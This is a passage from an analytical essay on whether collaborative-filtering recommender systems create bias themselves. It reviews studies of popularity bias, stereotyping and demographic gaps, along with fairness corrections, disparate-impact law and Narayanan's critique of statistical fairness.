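Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025), in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, did both. They used three real datasets: a subset of Book-Crossing (88,552 ratings of books), MovieLens 1M (about a million ratings of films) and Epinion (912,441 ratings of products). They also made five synthetic datasets by keeping the record of who had rated which book in Book-Crossing and replacing the ratings. In one, the new ratings were random numbers from 1 to 10. In two others, all users tended to rate popular books higher (in one dataset) or lower (in the other). In the last two, only the 20% of users with the most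 ratings had one of these tendencies.

The researchers tested user-based filtering, matrix factorization and deep matrix factorization, which uses a neural network. They ran these in three software frameworks (LensKit, Cornac and Elliot) and recommended ten items to each user. One of their measures was popularity lift, the percentage by which the recommended items are more popular than the items already in a user's record. If the books in someone's record have 20 readers on average and the recommended books have 30, the lift is +50%.

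The random ratings are the most useful test here, because popular books were no better liked than obscure ones.

| Algorithm | Setting | Popularity lift, random ratings |
|---|---|---|
| User-based (LensKit) | At least 1 neighbour | −12.8% |
| User-based (LensKit) | At least 2 neighbours | +65.4% |
| Matrix factorization (Cornac) | Without offsets | −67.5% |
| Matrix factorization (Cornac) | With offsets | +74.5% |
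| Matrix factorization (LensKit) | Without offsets | −52.4% |
| Matrix factorization (LensKit) | With offsets | −49.7% |
| Deep matrix factorization (Elliot) | 32 factors | −8.5% |
| Deep matrix factorization (Elliot) | 64 factors | −10.2% |

The neighbour setting is the minimum number of a user's neighbours who must have rated an item before the system will consider it. In Mira's example, only Ana had rated film D, so a minimum of two would have removed film D and left film E as the recommendation. Few books in the long tail have two readers in the same neighbourhood. The user-based rows in the table also leave out neighbours with negative similarity. "Offsets" are extra numbers the model fits to account for users who rate generously and items that everyone rates highly. (The software calls this the "bias" setting, which is a different use of the word.) The researchers tuned some other settings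 separately for each version, so adjacent rows may differ in more than the setting shown.

In one dataset, everybody rated popular books lower. When the system ignored neighbours with negative similarity and required one neighbour, the lift was −35.8%, as one would hope. When it counted those neighbours, the lift was +187.2%. Daniil and colleagues explain that a negative neighbour's opinion counts in reverse, so if people with opposite tastes dislike a popular book, the system becomes more likely to recommend it. This makes the bias towards popular books hard to attribute to the ratings.

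The ratings mattered just as much. With matrix factorization in Cornac, including offsets, the lift was +647.1% when the heaviest users rated popular books higher and −53.3% when they rated them lower. Only the ratings differed between the two cases, and mostly those of a fifth of the users.

Every algorithm strongly propagated popularity bias in some settings but not in others, and the same was true of every dataset. Even changing the software could reverse the result. On the real Book-Crossing ratings, matrix factorization with offsets gave a lift of −40.2% in Cornac and +46.5% in LensKit. With the random ratings, the lift was positive in Cornac and negative in LensKit.

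This counts against the claim that bias comes from the data alone, since a small change of settings turned a negative lift into a large positive one while the ratings stayed the same. It also counts against Stinson's more general statements. *Algorithms are not neutral* describes collaborative filtering as known to suffer from popularity bias, but Daniil and colleagues found that popularity bias is not inevitable even when a few items have most of the ratings. A safer claim is that particular versions of collaborative filtering produce it from particular data. The data remained uneven even with random ratings, because the record of who had rated what was still real and kept its long tail. The bias in the table needed both that long tail and a rule that responded to it.

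Versions that avoided popularity bias did not always recommend well, either. On MovieLens 1M, increasing the minimum from one neighbour to ten raised the lift from −91.9% to +22.0% and the NDCG score from 0.003 to 0.048. NDCG is higher when items the user likes appear near the top of the list. The version with no popularity bias recommended obscure films that hardly anyone in the test had watched. Cañamares and Castells found that standard tests favour popular items, so the higher score may partly reflect the test rather than better recommendations. Still, a designer who tuned the system for accuracy would have chosen the setting with more popularity bias without thinking about popularity.

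### A limit that better data does not remove

*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that enough good ratings would make the choice of algorithm irrelevant. If Bob and Alice both like one item and Alice dislikes another, collaborative filtering tends to infer that Bob will dislike the second item too. Someone who likes two items that few people like together may therefore never see both in the same list of recommendations.

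In matrix factorization, the cause of the bias is geometric. Suppose a model describes four films by the lists (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a user by the list (*p*, *q*). The films' scores are then *p*, *q*, −*p* and −*q*. Each film can come first for some user, but (1, 0) and (−1, 0) can never be the clear top two, however highly a user rates them both. The lower of their two scores is always zero or less, and at least one of the other two films always scores zero or more.

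Guo and colleagues prove that this can happen for recommendation lists of any fixed length, even when the system can recommend every item individually. They also prove that a different model avoids it, by giving each user several lists of numbers and scoring each item with whichever list gives it the highest score. With the lists (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a user's scores for the four films are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the two films that could never appear together now rank highest. In general, every combination of items can be recommended if each item can be recommended individually and the user has at least as many lists as there are places in the recommendations.

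The researchers then simulated 20,000 users and 500 items. A fifth of the users were a minority who liked a minority topic and one of the majority topics equally. The ratings were accurate apart from random noise. A standard single-list model recommended two items to each user, and over 99% of the items it recommended to minority users came from the minority topic. If the model had known their tastes perfectly, the share would have been about 45%. Minority users never received a pair of items from two different topics, although 30% of their pairs should have been mixed. On real ratings from MovieLens, the model could recommend 89% of the 400 most popular films individually, but users received only 8.1% of the possible pairs.

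The simulation made the minority's tastes unusually distinct by design, and a list of two leaves little room for variety. The limit is also less absolute than the four-film example suggests. With longer lists of numbers, the researchers could usually construct a user for whom a given pair would rank highest. But standard training did not find such solutions, even with 128 numbers per user, though the prediction error fell.

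More ratings from the same people would not remove this limit, because the theorem holds whatever a user's history contains. Different ratings from everyone else might, since the model learns the films' lists from the whole population, and two films would move closer together if more people liked both. But that would require other people to have different tastes, so it would not be a correction of the data. Using several lists per user removes the limit without changing the ratings, and the result is still collaborative filtering.

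## Who is served worse, and what fairness work should change

Guo and colleagues' minority users were simulated. To show that skewed recommendations lead to injustice, Stinson needs to identify real people who unfairly lose something. *Algorithms are not neutral* points to people at the edges of a distribution, who are often members of marginalized groups. Designers usually tune a recommender for the best average accuracy, and a system tuned that way works worst for these people.

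### From the margins to marginalized people

An average can hide a loss to a minority of users. Suppose 90 users have mainstream tastes and ten do not, and that version A of a recommender scores 0.30 for the 90 and 0.10 for the ten, an average of 0.28, while version B scores 0.28 and 0.24, an average of 0.276. A designer who goes by the average will choose A, although it is only slightly better for the 90 and gives the ten less than half the score they would get from B. Fernando Diaz, who has researched search and recommendation at Yahoo, Microsoft and Spotify, described the same effect in an interview with Davidson (2021), in *Recommendation algorithms could contribute to inequality*. Diaz added that the effect changes what musicians have an incentive to make.

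The next step, linking the edges of a distribution to marginalized groups, is harder. In the companion paper, Stinson points out that members of minority groups are often at the margins of distributions of human traits. For example, manufacturers calibrated blood oxygen monitors for lighter skin, so the monitors often miss dangerously low oxygen levels in people with dark skin. Here the trait that puts people at the edge of the distribution is also the one they face discrimination for.

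Users with unusual tastes aren't necessarily socially marginalized. A wealthy collector of Renaissance lute music is at the edge of the distribution of taste, while a poor teenager who plays chart hits is in the middle. Gulsoy, Yalcin and Bilge (2025), in *EquiRate*, review a study in which less extroverted users got less fair recommendations with respect to popularity, and few people would call introverts a marginalized group. The claim that users at the edge are often marginalized therefore needs evidence, at least for recommenders.

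The companion paper also describes how the link could come about. It borrows a definition of "oppressive things" from the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner, who say that such things are biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, are partly produced by that system, and support it. Stinson imagines a development team, mostly middle-class white men with mainstream tastes, who never consider that their recommender might fail people unlike themselves. It under-recommends works by and for minorities, those works sell badly, and their makers cannot fund new ones. Such a recommender would meet all three conditions, but only because Stinson stipulates that it does. Research is needed to find out whether any particular recommender meets them.

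Some of the harms Stinson describes wouldn't appear in an accuracy score. After someone watches a season of *RuPaul's Drag Race*, Netflix might recommend many LGBTQ titles that are otherwise unrelated to what that person watches. Stinson holds that such stereotyping wrongs people even if they like some of the titles.

### Measured differences between groups

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, tested whether recommenders work equally well for users of different ages and genders. They found differences on two datasets, but smaller groups only sometimes got worse recommendations, which suggests that group size alone doesn't explain the differences.

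In a follow-up, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022) used the listening records of 358,868 users of the music site Last.fm and the film ratings of 6,040 MovieLens users. They trained one matrix-factorization model, hid a fifth of each test user's artists or films, and generated 1,000 recommendations per user. Their main measure of recommendation utility was NDCG. As a check, they grouped users by the last digit of their ID numbers and found no significant difference between the groups.

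Utility was higher for men than for women on both datasets, and it fell with age. On Last.fm, the decline was steady once the researchers divided users into age groups of roughly equal size. Last.fm users from countries with more users also got better recommendations. The researchers did not find the same trend when they sorted countries by GDP per person, as a stand-in for social marginalization.

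The comparison of countries is probably the most direct test of "often", because it separates having few users from being poor. Countries with few users tended to get worse recommendations, but poverty was not linked to worse recommendations in the same way. The test is crude, though, since a Last.fm user in a poor country need not be poor.

The gender gap on Last.fm also depends on the measure. It did not appear on two other measures, one that uses only the position of the first item the user likes and one that gives most weight to the top of the list. The men's advantage may therefore come mainly from artists too far down the list of 1,000 for anyone to scroll to.

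Neophytou and colleagues next asked whether these gaps could be explained by how much people used the service and how mainstream their tastes were. To measure how mainstream a user's tastes were, they devised a "pop-index", the largest number *p* such that *p*% of the user's items have also attracted at least *p*% of the other users. For example, if a listener has a pop-index of 8, then 8% of the artists they have played have each been played by at least 8% of the other listeners.

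On MovieLens, users with more mainstream tastes got better recommendations, as Stinson's argument predicts. On Last.fm the relationship was U-shaped, so listeners with the most unusual tastes also got good recommendations. The researchers suspect this is because people play the same artists repeatedly, which lets a system succeed by recommending what a listener already plays. That explanation is a little puzzling, since the model wasn't shown the artists it was tested on. Another possibility is that fans of obscure music share so many obscure artists that the system can easily match them with each other.

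The researchers then trained a second model to predict each user's NDCG score from that user's characteristics. Usage was the best predictor on both datasets and the pop-index came next, ahead of age, gender and country. Their breakdown of Last.fm users by group, with usage split into seven levels, suggests why. (The last column adds up rounded figures, so it is approximate.)

| Last.fm users | Lowest usage level | Highest usage level | Pop-index of 8 or more |
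|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or under | 11% | 17% | 62% |
| Aged 34 or over | 24% | 9% | 44% |
| Men | 13% | 16% | 54% |
| Women | 16% | 11% | 62% |

Older users fit Stinson's account fairly well, because they listened less and had less mainstream tastes. Women don't fit it, because their NDCG scores were lower than men's even though their tastes were slightly more mainstream. Their lower usage is a more plausible explanation for this gap than unusual taste.

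So usage and popularity may explain part of the differences between groups. Neophytou and colleagues do not conclude that the system is fair, because people who get poor recommendations may use a service less, which leaves less data for improving their recommendations and makes them even worse. They cannot tell from their data whether low usage or poor recommendations came first.

The study also left out the people for whom this matters most, those who tried the service, got bad suggestions and gave up. To avoid the cold-start problem, the researchers removed Last.fm users with 40 or fewer artists, about a tenth of the total, and MovieLens includes only people who rated at least 20 films. If older people and women are more common among light users in general, as they are in the table, the true gaps could be larger. The results also call for caution because the researchers ran only one model,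 on default settings, and Daniil and colleagues' results changed a lot with the configuration.

Neophytou and colleagues cite Stinson's preprint for the claim that recommenders may amplify biases already in their data. This is weaker than the claim its title might suggest, that the method produces bias even from clean data.

### What corrections can and cannot fix

None of this means a service should give up collaborative filtering. In trials of a website that recommends stories of recovery to people with mental health problems, *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives* judged collaborative filtering the fairer approach by gender and ethnicity. Unfairness seems to have depended more on what the researchers asked participants to rate than on the choice of collaborative algorithm. In one trial, median unfairness by gender was between 0.37 and 0.43 for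 ratings of how hopeful a story made people feel, and between 0.66 and 0.73 for ratings of how similar they felt to the story or its narrator.

*Algorithms are not neutral* also describes corrections to collaborative filtering, including weighting ratings by recency or popularity, choosing more varied neighbours, and promoting new items. Recency weights help a new film compete with one that has been collecting ratings for ten years. Choosing more varied neighbours makes it more likely that someone who likes both thrillers and documentaries is matched with fans of each. Promoting new items gives them their first few ratings.

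For the reader of medieval Persian medical texts, dividing by popularity overrated a pamphlet that only one neighbour owned. A rule that penalises popularity less multiplies the number of neighbours who own an item by the logarithm of 1 ÷ (the fraction of all users who own it).

| Item | Owners among ten neighbours | Share of all users | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | 8 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.8 |
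| Medical text | 4 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 27.6 |
| Pamphlet | 1 | 0.001% | 11.51 | 11.5 |

The medical text now ranks first, ahead of one person's pamphlet. But the designer had to know that popularity was the problem. Stinson notes that any correction requires somebody to have identified the bias already. Popularity weights might do little for the women on Last.fm, whose tastes were already mainstream.

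Other corrections alter the data. Gulsoy and colleagues' *EquiRate* adds synthetic ratings to unpopular items before training, because they see the uneven distribution of ratings as the root cause of popularity bias. This is close to LeCun's remedy, and it means inventing opinions that nobody expressed. With suitable tuning, several versions reduced popularity bias and made recommendations more diverse. Gulsoy and colleagues also found that some prominent existing methods often failed to balance accuracy against aims such as diversity and novelty. They judged this by a combined index they designed, so the result depends partly on how the index weights each aim.

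Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026), in *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, add invented data for users instead of items. Their method finds users who have few ratings or get low scores. For one such user at a time, it adds items that a second recommender expects the user to like, as if the user had chosen them, and retrains the first recommender. If the scores improve, the final training data include invented choices for that user. On a small MovieLens dataset, the method reached an NDCG of 0.199 for the top ten recommendations, compared with 0.096 for the best of four other fairness methods.

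That comparison doesn't show how the method affects accuracy relative to an ordinary recommender, and the design has other drawbacks. Retraining for each candidate would take a lot of computation on a service with millions of users. A user also qualifies if the total score for all users rises, even if that user's own score falls, so the method can leave an under-served person worse off. The choices it finally adds are the recommender's own top predictions. If those predictions are wrong for someone, the recommender is then trained on them as though the person had confirmed them, which is a version of the feedback loop Stinson criticizes.

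Baidya and colleagues also describe an earlier method that reordered recommendations to narrow the gap between the most active or highest-spending 5% of users and everyone else. The method lowered the quality of recommendations for the favoured 5%. Whether that is a reason to reject it is a moral question. Moving from version A to version B in the earlier example also leaves the 90 mainstream users worse off, but many people would accept that loss of 0.02 to raise the other ten from 0.10 to 0.24.

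It also isn't obvious that removing a statistical bias makes a system fairer. Petrov (2026) tested this in a Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *Algorithmc bias in Recommender Systems*, and found a noticeable benefit from the extra diversity that debiasing methods bring. Some algorithms designed for fairness, but not all, did better on data where ratings were missing at random. Petrov describes bias as something system design often produces unintentionally, and fairness as an ethical decision by the designers. On that view, debiasing can help, but someone still has to decide who should get what.

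### A legal test that looks at the inputs

The view that bias comes only from data or people can affect the law. Under the principle of disparate impact, US housing law prohibits practices with unjustified discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. Once a plaintiff shows that a practice harms a protected group more than others, the defendant must justify it. Even if the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

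In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed special defences for defendants who rely on algorithms. One defence was to show that the model's inputs were not substitutes or close proxies for protected characteristics such as race, and that the model predicted what it was supposed to predict. Schneider (2020), in *Locked Out by Big Data*, warned that the proposal would undermine disparate-impact law. The test checks for bias in the inputs, but Stinson is concerned with bias that arises from what the algorithm does with them, and says in the 2021 preprint that the algorithms criticized there would pass. That seems plausible for most of them, since a single click rarely reveals a user's race.

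The test never came into force. The department dropped the defences written for algorithms from its final rule in September 2020, a federal court blocked that rule a month later, and the department restored its older standard in 2023. In January 2026 it proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts. But claims do not depend only on those regulations. Kim and Eisler (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, cite the 2015 Supreme Court decision that extended disparate-impact liability to the Fair Housing Act. They also note that in employment cases the statute requires plaintiffs to identify the particular practice causing the disparity. Under such a requirement, it matters in practice whether an algorithm can count as the source of a bias.

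### Whether statistical fairness is the right target

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, doubts that much of this work addresses the real problem. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

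One of Narayanan's examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people for predicted crimes if the error rates were equal. Hiring software raises a similar question, because a tool that is equally useless for everybody could pass a bias audit. Vendors advertise that their products have passed such audits, but there is little good evidence that the products can predict job performance. One product, Retorio, gave a much higher score to the same video after someone digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate.

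The same doubt applies to comparisons of NDCG scores. Neophytou and colleagues mention an earlier study of search engines in which the least satisfied users could have the highest measured utility, because they had stopped using the search engine for anything difficult. Two groups could therefore have equal scores even if one is content and the other has given up on using the system for harder tasks.

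Narayanan's essay covers systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets bail, a job or welfare, so it applies more directly to a recommender that ranks job candidates than to one that suggests films. It also conflicts with Stinson less than its title suggests. Stinson's example of alphabetical order supports Narayanan's point, since sorting by surname did no harm in the exam hall but delayed the start of school in Toronto. The school boards could have prevented that harm by hiring teachers sooner, without changing the algorithm. Narayanan also considers the statistics useful as diagnostics that can alert people to a discriminatory system, and credits public scrutiny with some changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener.

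Narayanan's and Stinson's views are most alike on the choice of objective. Stinson objects that researchers treat average accuracy as the obvious goal when it is a choice. Narayanan objects that engineers often set the goals of public systems, sometimes based on technical convenience. He wants a process that works out a compromise between the people affected and makes the result public. For a music service, that might mean asking listeners and musicians what makes a good list of recommendations before anyone chooses a measure. Larisa Mann, who took part in the same interview as Diaz, similarly recommended that communities help design the systems that circulate their music and that more of the money go back to them.
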